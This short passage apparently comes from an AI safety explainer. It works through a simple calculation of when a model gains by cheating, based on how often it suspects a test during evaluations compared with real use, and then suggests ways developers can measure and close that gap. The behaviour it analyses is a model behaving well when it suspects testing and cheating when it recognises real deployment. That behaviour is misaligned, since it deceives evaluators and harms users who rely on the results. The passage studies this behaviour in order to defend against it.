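If x is 5 percent, a bot gains by cheating when y is above about 10.5 percent. A bot that is still suspicious in 85 percent of real deals would therefore gain by cheating in the other 15 percent. If x is zero, any positive y is enough, so the bot gains by cheating if it can even occasionally recognise a single detail that appears only in real deals.

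Measuring how often a model suspects a test during tests gives only x. To find out whether the model can tell tests from ordinary use, a developer also has to measure how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. If it often suspects a test in both settings, it may even behave better in deployment, because it expects cheating to have consequences. The developer can lower y by making real deals look more like tests, or raise x by building tests from records of real use.
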